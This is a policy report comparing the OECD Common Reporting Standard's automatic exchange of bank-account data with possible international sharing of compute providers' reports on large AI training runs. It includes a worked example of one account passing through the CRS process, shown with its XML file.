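# Automatic tax-data exchange under the OECD Common Reporting Standard as a model for sharing reports on AI training runs

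## The two kinds of report and the question of exchanging them

Under the Common Reporting Standard (CRS), tax authorities exchange data every year on the financial accounts of each other's residents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, drew up the standard in 2014 with the G20 group of large economies. The OECD (2025) counts 116 participating jurisdictions, which include sovereign states and territories with their own tax laws, such as Jersey and the Cayman Islands. In 2024 they exchanged information on 171 million accounts holding almost EUR 13 trillion.

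A few governments have required or proposed another kind of report, in which companies that rent out computing capacity would tell the authorities about customers who use it to train very large AI models. Governments have no arrangement like the CRS for exchanging these reports, and the question here is whether one could work.

### Accounts that a tax office cannot see

A person who lives in one country and keeps savings in another usually owes tax at home on what the savings earn. If the account were at a local bank, the tax office could order the bank to report the interest. It has no such power over a foreign bank, so it depends on the account holder to declare the income. The EU Tax Observatory's *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (2026) estimates that people hold offshore financial wealth equal to 7% of world GDP, and that before the reforms of the past decade owners failed to report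 more than 90% of it.

Tax authorities had long been able to help each other through exchange on request. One authority writes to another about a particular taxpayer, and the other obtains the bank records and sends them back. Governments still use this channel heavily. According to the OECD, 139 jurisdictions took part in 2024 and asked about at least 32 000 taxpayers. Replies are also reasonably quick. The 39 jurisdictions covered in the OECD's *New Global Forum report highlights global progress on transparency* (2026) received more than 18 000 requests in 2023 and 2024 and answered 84% of them within six months.

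A tax office can only ask a foreign authority about somebody it already suspects, and it must know roughly which country to ask. Often the only evidence that would raise suspicion about a resident is the hidden account itself. The office therefore never asks about the people who have hidden their money best, however promptly foreign authorities reply. Motive is also a problem. Cockfield, a legal scholar who analyses tax cooperation in terms of its transaction costs, counts among them taxpayers' preference for secrecy and the mixed incentives of tax authorities. An authority that answers a request uses its own staff's time to help another country collect revenue.

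In spontaneous exchange, an authority that finds information relevant to another country passes it on without being asked. The receiving country doesn't have to suspect anything, but an official in the sending country has to recognise that a document matters to someone else. Governments have made such exchange compulsory in one field, tax rulings, which tell a company in advance how a tax office will treat its affairs. An OECD standard requires governments to identify the rulings that could affect other countries and send them over. Transfer Pricing News' *OECD publishes peer review reports on harmful tax practices* reports that 113 jurisdictions fully meet this standard and that reviewers made 46 recommendations to the other 26 on their legal or operational framework for finding and sending the rulings.

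Automatic exchange does not depend on anyone suspecting or noticing anything. Each government requires its banks and other financial institutions to report all accounts of a defined kind whose holders live in other participating jurisdictions, and sends the data to the holders' home tax authorities on a fixed schedule. The CRS covers most bank deposits, financial assets that a custodian keeps for a client, life insurance contracts and financial investments. The OECD explains that in certain cases it also covers accounts held by a company or other entity that the taxpayer controls. According to *Evolving Networks* (Morriss and Ku, 2025), the exchange takes place once a year, within nine months of the end of the calendar year.

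According to the 2024 figures, governments automatically sent each other data on roughly 5 000 accounts for every taxpayer about whom one of them made a request. Most of those accounts presumably belong to people who have done nothing wrong, and an account record does not show evasion until the home tax office compares it with a tax return. Requests are therefore still useful. A tax office can use the yearly data to decide whom to ask about, then request the details.

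### Training runs and what they consume

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots consists largely of a very long list of numbers, and a training run is the computation that sets them. Thousands of specialised chips process a large body of text or other data, and the software adjusts the numbers step by step to improve the model's predictions. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) divides a model's life into four stages: experimenting with designs, training the model, refining it on smaller sets of data, and putting it to use. It singles out training as an especially practical stage to monitor because training requires so much computing.

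The usual measure of a training run's size is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on decimal numbers. FLOP counts the total work that goes into a run. The similar-looking FLOPS, with a final S for "per second", gives the speed of a chip or of a whole installation. A simple product connects them:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of each chip in FLOPS × seconds of use × share of the peak speed that the chips reach in practice

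A US executive order, since revoked, called for reports on training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of that size would need around 60 000 Nvidia H100s, a leading AI chip at the time, operating for 90 days at 34% of their peak speed, or some 214 trillion useful operations a second per chip.

Governments care about what a model can do, but they have two reasons to count the arithmetic used to train it. First, the count tracks ability fairly well. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, call total training compute (computing power) a key determinant of a model's capabilities. They report that the compute used to train the top models grew 1.5 billion times in fourteen years, which fits with the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), which describes a doubling roughly every six months over the past decade.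 Second, counting is practical. Large-scale training takes place in big data centres full of expensive hardware, which the UN document describes as easier to monitor than data or algorithms. A regulator can also estimate the FLOP of a run before it ends, whereas tests of ability need a model to test. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that such tests miss dangers nobody has thought to look for.

As algorithms improve, developers can reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a fixed FLOP threshold catches fewer and fewer of the intended training runs. Al Ramiah and colleagues want an expert panel to revise the threshold regularly, guided by broad tests of ability. Reporting on bank accounts doesn't have this problem, because a euro of interest is taxable income whatever technology the bank uses.

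### What a compute provider knows about its customers

A compute provider is a company that gives others access to data-centre computing capacity, usually by renting it out over the internet. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud are the best known. Many AI developers rent hardware because it is so expensive to buy. Much like a bank, the provider keeps records on these customers for its own business reasons. Heim and colleagues used interviews and published privacy policies to work out which records providers keep and how far a customer could falsify them.

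| Kind of data | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Could a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, card data, internet address | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Billing records | Type and number of machines, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Activity across a group of linked machines | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes | In part, probably at a cost in speed |
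| Activity inside one machine | How busy its chips and their memory are | Some do | In part, probably at a cost in speed |
| Content of the work | Code, training data, settings | No, by design | The provider has nothing to check |

The billing records matter most, because the customer can hardly tamper with them and they are enough for a first estimate of FLOP. The provider multiplies the peak speed of the rented chips by the hours of rental and an assumed rate of use. Heim and colleagues call this the theoretical compute budget. It is an upper limit on what the customer could have done, since the customer may instead have used the same machines to run several small jobs or serve a finished model to the public. Measurements from the chips and the network give a more accurate, "empirical" figure.

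A provider has to infer from the pattern of activity whether a customer was training a model. Training keeps many chips steadily busy and exchanging data with each other, with little outside traffic. Heim and colleagues cite an experiment in which software that learned such patterns from more than 3 000 jobs identified the type of AI model with 95% accuracy. They caution that the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware, and that a 5% error rate may be too high if every false alarm is reported to a regulator. Nobody in those tests tried to hide what they were running. A provider can state with some confidence who rented how much capacity and when, and can probably recognise a very large training run. It cannot tell what the model is for or what data went into it without reading the customer's files.

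A bank's report is credible because the bank has little to gain from hiding a customer's interest income. Tax scholars call this a third-party report, and a cloud company can produce one too when it rents machines to an unrelated developer. But Google trains models in its own data centres, and other leading developers have had close financial ties to the companies that supply their computing. Heim and colleagues see unusually strong incentives for false reporting in such cases, because both sides profit from fast progress, and they recommend outside scrutiny and protection for whistleblowers. Much of the most advanced work happens inside or alongside these few companies, so this problem affects a good part of what a government would most want to know about.

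### Why a government would look abroad

The ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, cites Oxford researchers who found that only 32 countries host the data centres that provide the computing power essential for advanced AI. Developers in other countries have to rent computing power abroad or do without it. Their governments can regulate them but cannot order a foreign provider to hand over its records. Tax offices have long had a similar difficulty with foreign banks.

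Stricter rules at home may also send the work abroad. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, warns that if the United States acted alone, customers might turn to providers in less regulated countries and providers might move their business into foreign companies. Heim and colleagues expect some states to try to attract such business, as Ireland drew multinational companies with a low corporate tax rate. How readily developers would move is uncertain, and Heim and colleagues call for research on the question.

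A developer could also avoid being reported by splitting a run between countries. Suppose it trains a model for 5 × 10^25 FLOP with a provider in one country, then copies the half-finished model to a provider in a second country and trains it for another 5 × 10^25. The whole run reaches 10^26 FLOP, but each provider sees only half of it. Heim and colleagues doubt that many developers could do this at a significant scale. If the reporting threshold is just above the largest existing models, a next-generation model would need about ten times as much computing, and its developer would have to find more than ten providers with enough capacity and avoid detection by all of them. Heim and colleagues still advise providers to record the rate at which a customer computes as well as the total, because a high rate reveals a large run even when the total at one provider stays low. If governments exchanged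 only reports on runs above the threshold, they would miss a split run, so they would need a lower threshold or one based on the rate.

### The proposal, and who has come near it

This report examines a proposal for governments to exchange training-run reports periodically, automatically and in one standard format, as they exchange account data under the CRS. Each participating government would require compute providers on its territory to report customers who use more than a set amount of computing power. The reports might resemble those in a 2024 US proposal, which, according to Lawfare, covered the computing power a run was expected to use, its start and completion dates, and information about the model. The government would send the reports on a fixed date to the countries entitled to them, without waiting for a request.

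The tax system offers no ready answer to which countries should receive training-run reports or how to deliver them in time. An account report goes to the country where the holder is resident for tax, because that country has a claim on the income. A training-run report might interest the developer's home government, the country where the provider has its head office, or any country that the finished model could harm. The CRS timetable is also slow for this purpose. A report on a 90-day run that ended in March could reach another government as late as September of the following year, well after the developer had released the model.

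A search found no published comparison between the CRS and reports on computing, so this section makes one. Several authors have come close. Heim and colleagues suggest that US providers could report to the government of the allied country where a customer is based, on condition that the two governments exchange some information. This would spare American companies a conflict with foreign privacy law. Under the CRS, by contrast, a bank reports only to the government of the country where it operates, which then exchanges the data with other governments. Heim and colleagues use the Financial Action Task Force as their international model. It sets standards against money laundering and reviews how countries apply them, but it does not run a yearly transfer of account records between governments.

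Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, had already borrowed from banking the duty to establish customers' true identities. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a treaty proposal, asks states to impose that duty and other reporting obligations on cloud companies within their borders. Al Ramiah and colleagues do use taxation as a comparison, likening limits on computing to the tax code, advance checks on buyers to payroll withholding, and inspections to audits, but these are all domestic parts of a tax system. For international models they turn to the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties and to export controls, which suit their aim of stopping very large runs altogether. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Importance of AI international reporting regimes highlighted at key summits*, from around the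 time of the Seoul AI summit, discusses an international reporting regime for developers and compute providers. It names two obstacles, customer confidentiality and states' national security concerns, and suggests that providers report only metadata where possible and that some exceptions may be necessary.

In *Don't Let the US Sit Out AI's Version of the Olympics*, Werfel (2025) credits FATCA, the 2010 US law that requires foreign institutions to report accounts belonging to Americans, with leading to the CRS. Danny Werfel ran the US tax administration until January 2025 and had earlier led it briefly while it put FATCA into effect. He offers the path from FATCA to the CRS as evidence that the United States can build lasting international rules when it takes part, as he wants it to do on AI. He writes about American influence over AI rules in general and does not discuss reports on computing.

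## Training-run reports that governments have required or proposed

Developers can report their own training runs, much as taxpayers file returns, or compute providers can report them as third parties, like banks under the CRS.

As of late November 2026, the European Union requires developers to report their largest models, but no published rule requires compute providers to report regularly to any government on how much computing each customer has used. In 2024, the United States proposed requiring reports on some customers, but it did not finish the rule. It collects information through its export controls, mostly about where AI chips go and who owns or controls the companies that use them.

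### Developers reporting on their own models

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the US Commerce Department to collect reports from companies training models above 10^26 FLOP. The order also required reports on very large computing clusters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the cluster threshold as 10^20 operations per second, with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. At full theoretical speed, a cluster of that size could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in under 12 days. Reports on clusters would therefore show who could train such a model, whether or not they had started.

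The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs US export controls, proposed detailed rules in September 2024. According to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, companies would have had to notify BIS every quarter of any training or newly acquired cluster above the thresholds. Companies with nothing to report would have had to confirm this each quarter. Without such confirmations, an agency can't tell a company that has no large runs from one that has failed to report them.

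The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposal covered much more than the number of operations (FLOP) used in training. Skadden's *US AI Industry Reporting for Duty* (2024), a law firm's summary, lists other information that companies would report, including who owns and holds a model's weights (the numbers that training sets), how the company protects them, and how the model performed in structured tests. The Bureau argued that it needed this information to make sure that models could withstand cyberattacks and that hostile states could not easily misuse them. Details of how a company protects its weights would be much harder to share with a foreign government than a FLOP total, since a leak could help someone steal the model.

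AGORA still listed the rule as unfinished in November 2024. President Trump revoked the underlying order in January 2025, and BIS appears never to have issued a final version.

The EU's AI Act is now the main law under which a public authority learns how much computing went into a model. Under Article 52, a model's developer (which the Act calls its "provider") must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. On the assumptions that Heim and colleagues used for the American threshold, a run of that size needs about 6 000 H100 chips for 90 days. The Act presumes that a model above the threshold poses "systemic risk". As Ansari explains, its developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

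Developers notify the Commission once per model and file no yearly return. The technical documentation gives more detail. Annex XI of the Act requires it to include the computing used for training, the training time and the energy consumed. The developer must keep this documentation up to date and give it to the Commission's AI Office or a national authority on request. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher.

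These duties depend on whether the developer puts the model on the EU market, not on where it trains the model. An American company that sells in Europe must notify the Commission directly, so the Commission doesn't need the US government to pass on the information. But the Commission may not learn of a model trained in a European data centre for use only outside Europe. A developer that keeps a model for its own use could also fall outside the rules, depending on how the Commission interprets "placing on the market".

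Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to keep the information they obtain confidential. They may share it with regulators outside the EU if the exchange is necessary and they have a confidentiality arrangement with the other country. EU law therefore already permits some sharing of compute data. Necessity is easier to show for an answer to a specific question than for a yearly transfer of every notification, and lawyers would probably have to settle whether a standing exchange could qualify.

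California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws imposing duties on developers of the most powerful models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Large developers must publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of certain risk assessments. They do not have to tell the state how much compute they used to train a model, although that figure determines whether the law covers it. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

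China's 2023 measures on generative AI services have no compute threshold. Providers of public services that could influence opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms, and officials may ask about the source and scale of the training data. In the United Kingdom, the AI Security Institute has agreements with developers to test their models before release.

Ansari finds the same weakness in the American, European and British approaches, which all rely on figures that developers supply about themselves. None of the three governments has an independent technical means of checking those figures or discovering an undisclosed run. The Commission can demand the developer's records, but it has no matching report from the chip supplier, like a tax office that has every taxpayer's return but no bank statements to check them against.

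### Cloud companies reporting on their customers

Order 14110 also provided for reports from cloud companies, and the Commerce Department proposed a rule for these in January 2024. According to *U.S. Department Of Commerce Issues Proposed Rule Impacting AI* (2024), a guide by the consulting firm Ankura, the rule would have covered US companies that rent out computing infrastructure and the foreign companies that resell their services. They would have had to verify customers' identities and collect their names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and internet addresses. US providers would have had to certify each year that they and their resellers had a working system for doing so.

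The companies would also have had to report any transaction by or for a foreign person that resulted, or could result, in the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. These are the reports Lawfare described, which would have included expected computing power and dates. A provider would have filed a report when it learned of such a transaction, so the government might have heard of a training run before it ended.

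The proposal resembled the CRS in that American cloud companies would have reported training by foreign customers, just as banks report accounts held by residents of other countries. But the reports would have gone to the Commerce Department. Sending them on to the customer's home government, as tax authorities do with account data, would have needed a separate agreement.

The 2024 proposal covered only foreign customers, which left a large gap in domestic oversight because many of the leading developers are American. Heim and colleagues, who used the order as a case study in 2024, recommended that providers also record and validate domestic customers whose computing reached the threshold. They recommended that providers check the facts customers reported to regulators and, in some cases, refuse computing power to a customer that lacked a required licence. The proposal included none of these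 duties.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US digital rights group, objected to the proposal in *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*. It argued that providers would collect too much personal data and keep it too long, possibly in breach of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. It also argued that the proposal directly conflicted with the Stored Communications Act, a US statute that bars online service providers from giving the government subscriber details such as email addresses and card numbers without a subpoena or other legal process. CDT asked the department to drop compulsory disclosure, limit it to companies the Act doesn't cover, or explain how to reconcile the rule with the Act.

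The proposal by Heim and colleagues addresses much of the concern about collecting too much. The records they would use leave out the customer's code and training data, and only the few customers working at the largest scale would need to appear in a report. A report could name a company and its FLOP total and leave out card and telephone numbers. The GDPR protects people rather than companies, so it would cover little in such a report.

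The conflict with the Stored Communications Act is harder to remove, because the Act restricts disclosure of records that a provider already holds. A government department can't override a statute by regulation. Congress could create an exception for training-run reports. Relying on subpoenas instead would mean asking about one customer at a time. Bank secrecy laws posed a similar obstacle, and governments had to change them before banks could report foreign customers.

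The proposal was never challenged in court. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed it as not finalised in March 2025, after the revocation. Ansari nevertheless says the order showed that reporting by cloud providers is operationally feasible, but adds that nobody has tested its accuracy against customers who try to evade it. The feasibility claim seems too generous. Providers collect the necessary data for billing, which is good evidence that they could report it, but a rule that never took effect cannot show how reporting works in practice.

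### What US export controls collect

The United States has since addressed computing again through its export rules, which restrict sales of advanced AI chips. BIS can require information from the companies that make, sell or use these chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an existing requirement that chip factories report on some of the companies they make chips for. BIS added other requirements in January and November 2026.

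| Information that BIS requires | Who supplies it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks on certain chip designers | Factories making their chips | Every quarter |
| Names of intended cloud customers from eight countries | Exporters seeking to sell certain chips to China or Macau | With the licence application |
| Details of chips sold to US-owned companies in five countries | The supplier, by most accounts | Every month |
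| Notice that a foreign data centre serves only recommendation systems | The exporter | When it claims the exemption |

The quarterly reports from chip factories show that BIS can already run a system in which companies report on their customers. But those customers design chips and may have no connection with AI training.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case approval of sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200. Applicants must name any intended remote users that are located in, or have a parent company headquartered in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. They get the names from the buyer or another party that knows them. They don't have to report how much computing each user will rent or for what purpose. BIS expected the change to bring only about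 100 more licence applications a year.

The rule of November 2026 deals with chips that are already abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aims to stop companies from getting round export restrictions by renting chips in third countries. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

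The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the Bureau's measure of a chip's computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation that this equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Under Heim and colleagues' assumptions, 750 H100s would need almost 20 years to perform 10^26 FLOP, and about two years to reach the EU's threshold. The rule therefore covers customers with far less computing power than those targeted by training-run rules. It measures the capacity available to a customer, not the total work done, so splitting a long run into shorter jobs would not avoid it. Customers from unlisted countries don't count towards the threshold unless they are using the machines on behalf of a company from a listed country.

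A data centre that already supplies such companies with significant computing power must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue. Its application reveals to the US government that it has such a customer. BIS will thus receive some reports about customers from providers that comply, but these arrive when a provider needs permission, not on a schedule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't define "significant" for this purpose, although BIS seems to have the same threshold in mind.

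Much of the remaining information passes between companies. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS expects suppliers to obtain and keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. WilmerHale adds that if the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a violation. A chip seller may therefore hold ownership details about the customers of data centres in many countries whose governments have no such details. The US government would see the records only if it asked for them.

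The most regular of the new requirements is a monthly report on chip sales. The November rule restricts sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts buyers with a US parent company if the sales are reported. WilmerHale and Morrison Foerster say the supplier must report, whereas Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) places the duty on the recipient. According to WilmerHale, the reports contain detailed product information. They would help BIS track the chips but would not show who later rented them.

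According to Katten, the same rule abolishes an earlier programme for approved foreign data centres. Avellar and Grunewald had cited that programme as a precedent because its members had to keep inventories of their chips and report to BIS twice a year.

Some of the new controls may not survive. WilmerHale notes that BIS used to advise that renting out computing power fell outside its export rules, and that BIS had supported a bill to extend its powers over remote access, which Congress has not passed. If courts decide that BIS needed the bill, they could strike down at least part of the November rule. BIS is also taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still revise the rule.

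Other governments have started to seek similar information. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. These figures, which cover a whole facility, would help officials estimate its computing capacity but would not identify its customers.

### A proposal for reports twice a year

Avellar and Grunewald published the most developed recent plan for regular provider reports in September 2026, two months before the new rule. They suppose that BIS lets foreign cloud companies buy American chips on condition that they supply no more than a fixed amount of FLOP to customers outside the United States. Each company would calculate each customer's total from its billing records and its logs of which machines the customer used. It would check the totals against the hours billed and send the figures to BIS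 or an approved auditor twice a year.

To limit the intrusion, Avellar and Grunewald would let BIS cover only customers who use more than a set number of chip-hours per quarter, in places with a high risk of forbidden uses. To deal with customers who split their work among several cloud companies, they propose a platform where the companies share information, modelled on one that American financial institutions use to detect fraud.

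They rate the method as moderately effective and think it could start within about a year. BIS would need more capacity first, because it has a small budget and outdated technology, and the system of approved auditors does not yet exist. The reporting timetable is also slow for training runs, since a developer could start and finish a 90-day run between two reports.

The provider's own interests are a more serious problem. Unlike a bank reporting a customer's interest income, a cloud company that had agreed to a limit would risk its supply of chips by reporting a customer above that limit. Avellar and Grunewald accept that most of their methods depend partly on trusting company documents that could be false. They cite a 2026 US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly showed inspectors non-working replicas of servers already smuggled to China. An auditor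 could catch some false totals by comparing usage records with power consumption, though a provider determined to cheat might alter both.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest that these methods could later help monitor international agreements on AI. Under their proposal, however, the data would go only to the United States. A cloud company in Malaysia, for example, would report its customers to the US government in return for chips, and the governments of Malaysia and of the customers' home countries would receive no data. FATCA began in much the same way, with foreign banks reporting their American customers under pressure from the United States.

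## One bank account through a year's exchange

Account data under the CRS pass through the tax authority of the bank's own country before they go abroad, unlike the reports in Avellar and Grunewald's plan. In an invented example, Marta Reis lives in Lisbon and keeps savings in a bank in Singapore. Her account earns EUR 1 600 in interest during 2025 and holds EUR 80 000 on 31 December.

| When | Who acts | What they do |
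|---|---|---|
| At the opening of the account | Reis and the bank | She states where she is resident for tax, and the bank checks her statement |
| 31 December 2025 | The bank | Records the balance and adds up the year's interest |
| During 2026, by a date that Singapore sets | The bank | Reports the account to Singapore's tax authority |
| By 30 September 2026 | Singapore's tax authority | Sends the data to Portugal |
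| After the file arrives | Portugal's tax authority | Checks the file and tells Singapore about errors |
| From autumn 2026 | Portugal's tax authority | Finds Reis in its own records and looks at her tax return |

A whole year's data travel together, so interest from January 2025 can be 20 months old by the time Portugal learns of it.

### Finding out where she is resident

The bank needs to establish that Reis is resident in Portugal for tax, using procedures called due diligence. The CRS, in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on the Standard for Automatic Exchange* (2014), has separate procedures for new and old accounts and for individuals and entities such as companies.

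Reis opened her account in 2022, after Singapore had adopted the CRS. She had to give the bank a self-certification, a signed statement of every country where she is resident for tax, with her date of birth and Portuguese tax identification number. The bank then had to confirm that the statement was reasonable by checking it against the other documents it collected, including those required by anti-money-laundering rules. A claim to live only in Singapore would have conflicted with a home address in Lisbon. If the bank later has reason to think the statement is wrong, for instance because she has moved, it must obtain a new one.

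The bank does not ask the Portuguese tax office to confirm any of this. Each country defines tax residence in its own law, often by the number of days a person spends there, and bank staff can only compare the customer's statement with the papers they hold. If a customer has convincing papers from a third country, the bank may therefore report her to the wrong government.

Banks already had many customers who had never signed such a statement when their countries adopted the CRS. For an individual's old account of up to USD 1 million, the bank may rely on a current home address if it has documents to support it. Otherwise it must search its electronic records for signs of residence abroad:

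- a note that the customer is resident in another country
- a home or mailing address there, including a post office box
- a telephone number there and none in the bank's own country
- a standing instruction to transfer money to an account there, unless the account is an ordinary deposit account
- a power of attorney or signing authority for someone with an address there
- an instruction to hold the customer's mail, or an address care of somebody else, if the bank has no other address

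If the search turns up only a Portuguese telephone number, the bank must treat the customer as a resident of Portugal unless it has both a self-certification and documents showing otherwise. If the search finds nothing, the bank doesn't have to do anything more until the customer's circumstances change. For accounts above USD 1 million, the bank must also search paper files from the past five years, unless its database already holds the same information. It must also ask the employee who looks after the customer. If that employee knows the customer lives in a participating country, the bank must report the account even if its files don't show this.

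Sometimes the only sign that a customer may live abroad is an instruction to hold mail, and the bank cannot establish where the customer lives. It then reports the account to its own tax authority as "undocumented". No other government receives the record, because nobody knows which one should.

A customer could try to stay below a threshold by dividing money among several accounts. The CRS requires the bank to add together a customer's accounts at the bank and at related companies, but only where its computer systems already link them, for example by a client number. It does not require banks to combine accounts at unrelated banks.

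### When a company holds the account

If Reis had put the money into a company and the company had opened the account, the bank would have obtained a self-certification of the company's own tax residence. It would also have had to find out whether the company was a "passive non-financial entity", broadly one whose income comes mainly from investments rather than trade.

If so, the bank would have to identify the company's controlling persons, the individuals who own or otherwise control it. It can take their names from its anti-money-laundering records, but for a new account it would rely on a self-certification from them or the company for where they live. Because Reis lives in Portugal, the bank would report the account for exchange with Portugal, with details of both Reis and the company. If the company were resident in another participating country, that country could also receive a report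 on the account.

An investment company might try to avoid this by claiming to be a financial institution, since financial institutions are supposed to report their own investors. The bank must still treat the company as passive if another financial institution manages it and it is located outside the CRS, where nobody would make it report.

A bank need not review an old company account until the company's total balance exceeds USD 250 000 at the end of a year, so an account with EUR 80 000 in it could go unreported for years. The CRS has no such minimum for new company accounts or for individuals' accounts.

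### What the bank reports

Deposit-taking banks, custodians, investment entities and certain insurers must report. Governments may exempt institutions that present a low risk of tax evasion, so long as the exemption doesn't undermine the purpose of the CRS. A branch reports to the country where it is located, so a Portuguese bank's branch in Singapore reports to Singapore.

| Field | Entry for Reis | Rule |
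|---|---|---|
| Name and address | Her name and Lisbon address | Always required |
| Tax residence | Portugal | The bank lists every country it has identified |
| Tax identification number | Her Portuguese number | The bank may leave it out if the country issues none, or if the account is old and the bank has no record of it |
| Date of birth | Her date of birth | The same exception applies to old accounts |
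| Place of birth | Blank | Required only if other national law makes the bank collect and report it, and the bank holds it electronically |
| Account number | Her account number | An equivalent identifier will do if there is none |
| Name and identifying number of the institution | The bank's | The number is required only if the institution has one |
| Balance or value at the end of the year | EUR 80 000 | For insurance, the cash or surrender value; for a closed account, the fact of closure |
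| Interest on a deposit account | EUR 1 600 | Total before any deductions |
| Interest, dividends and other income in a custodial account | None | A separate total for each |
| Proceeds from selling or redeeming assets in a custodial account | None | Total for the year |
| Payments to the holder of any other kind of account | None | Includes redemption payments |
| Currency | Euro | Required for every amount |

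When the holder is an entity, the bank reports the entity's name, address, residence and tax number. For a passive entity, it also gives these details, plus date and place of birth, for each reportable controlling person. The exception for missing tax numbers on old accounts is meant to be temporary, so the bank must make reasonable efforts to obtain them by the end of the second calendar year after it identified the account as reportable.

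The report leaves out individual deposits and withdrawals, the source of the money and the highest balance during the year. If Reis had moved her savings elsewhere on 30 December, the reported balance would have been close to zero, but the EUR 1 600 of interest would still have shown that she had substantial savings. If she had closed the account, the report would have shown the closure and the interest. An account that pays no interest and is empty at the end of the year would attract much less attention, however much money had passed through it.

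### The bank's filing in Singapore

The bank must report the 2025 data during 2026. It may hire a contractor to do this but remains responsible. Each government sets its own filing date, which must leave officials enough time to check the data and send them abroad by the end of September.

Many governments have their banks use the same file format that tax authorities use among themselves. The OECD's guide to the format, which BearingPoint's *CRS XML user guide* (2022) reproduces, includes a code that a bank can use to confirm that it has checked its customers and has nothing to report. The code serves the same purpose as the quarterly confirmations in the US proposal on training runs.

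Software can catch some mistakes at this point. It can reject a record with no surname, since every individual's record must have one. A missing tax number is harder to deal with, because the bank may have a valid reason for leaving it out. The software also can't tell whether Reis lives in Portugal. Singapore has no record of her Portuguese taxes, so a false self-certification with every field filled in would pass.

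Singapore's tax authority then sorts the accounts by the holder's country of residence and keeps those from its partner countries. The full edition of the standard from the OECD (2014) includes an optional "wider approach", under which banks determine the tax residence of all foreign customers, including those from countries not yet partners. This saves banks from searching their records again each time a new country joins.

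### The file for Portugal

Singapore puts its records on Portuguese residents into a file written in XML, a general-purpose format that labels each piece of data. The CRS schema fixes the labels, their order and the permitted codes. Exchanges of 2025 data use version 2.0 of the schema. Version 3.0 takes over in 2027, with room for the fields that the OECD's *International Standards for Automatic Exchange of Information in Tax Matters* (2023) added. A shortened file with Reis's account would look like this:

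```xml
<CRS_OECD version="2.0">
  <MessageSpec>
    <TransmittingCountry>SG</TransmittingCountry>
    <ReceivingCountry>PT</ReceivingCountry>
    <MessageType>CRS</MessageType>
    <MessageRefId>SG2025PT0001</MessageRefId>
    <MessageTypeIndic>CRS701</MessageTypeIndic>
    <ReportingPeriod>2025-12-31</ReportingPeriod>
    <Timestamp>2026-09-08T09:45:30</Timestamp>
  </MessageSpec>
  <CrsBody>
    <ReportingFI>
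      <!-- bank's name, number and address -->
      <DocSpec>
        <DocTypeIndic>OECD1</DocTypeIndic>
        <DocRefId>SG2025-FI1</DocRefId>
      </DocSpec>
    </ReportingFI>
    <ReportingGroup>
      <AccountReport>
        <DocSpec>
          <DocTypeIndic>OECD1</DocTypeIndic>
          <DocRefId>SG2025-AR1</DocRefId>
        </DocSpec>
        <AccountNumber>...</AccountNumber>
        <AccountHolder>
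          <!-- Reis's residence, tax number, name,
               address and date of birth -->
        </AccountHolder>
        <AccountBalance currCode="EUR">80000.00</AccountBalance>
        <Payment>
          <Type>CRS502</Type>
          <PaymentAmnt currCode="EUR">1600.00</PaymentAmnt>
        </Payment>
      </AccountReport>
    </ReportingGroup>
  </CrsBody>
</CRS_OECD>
```

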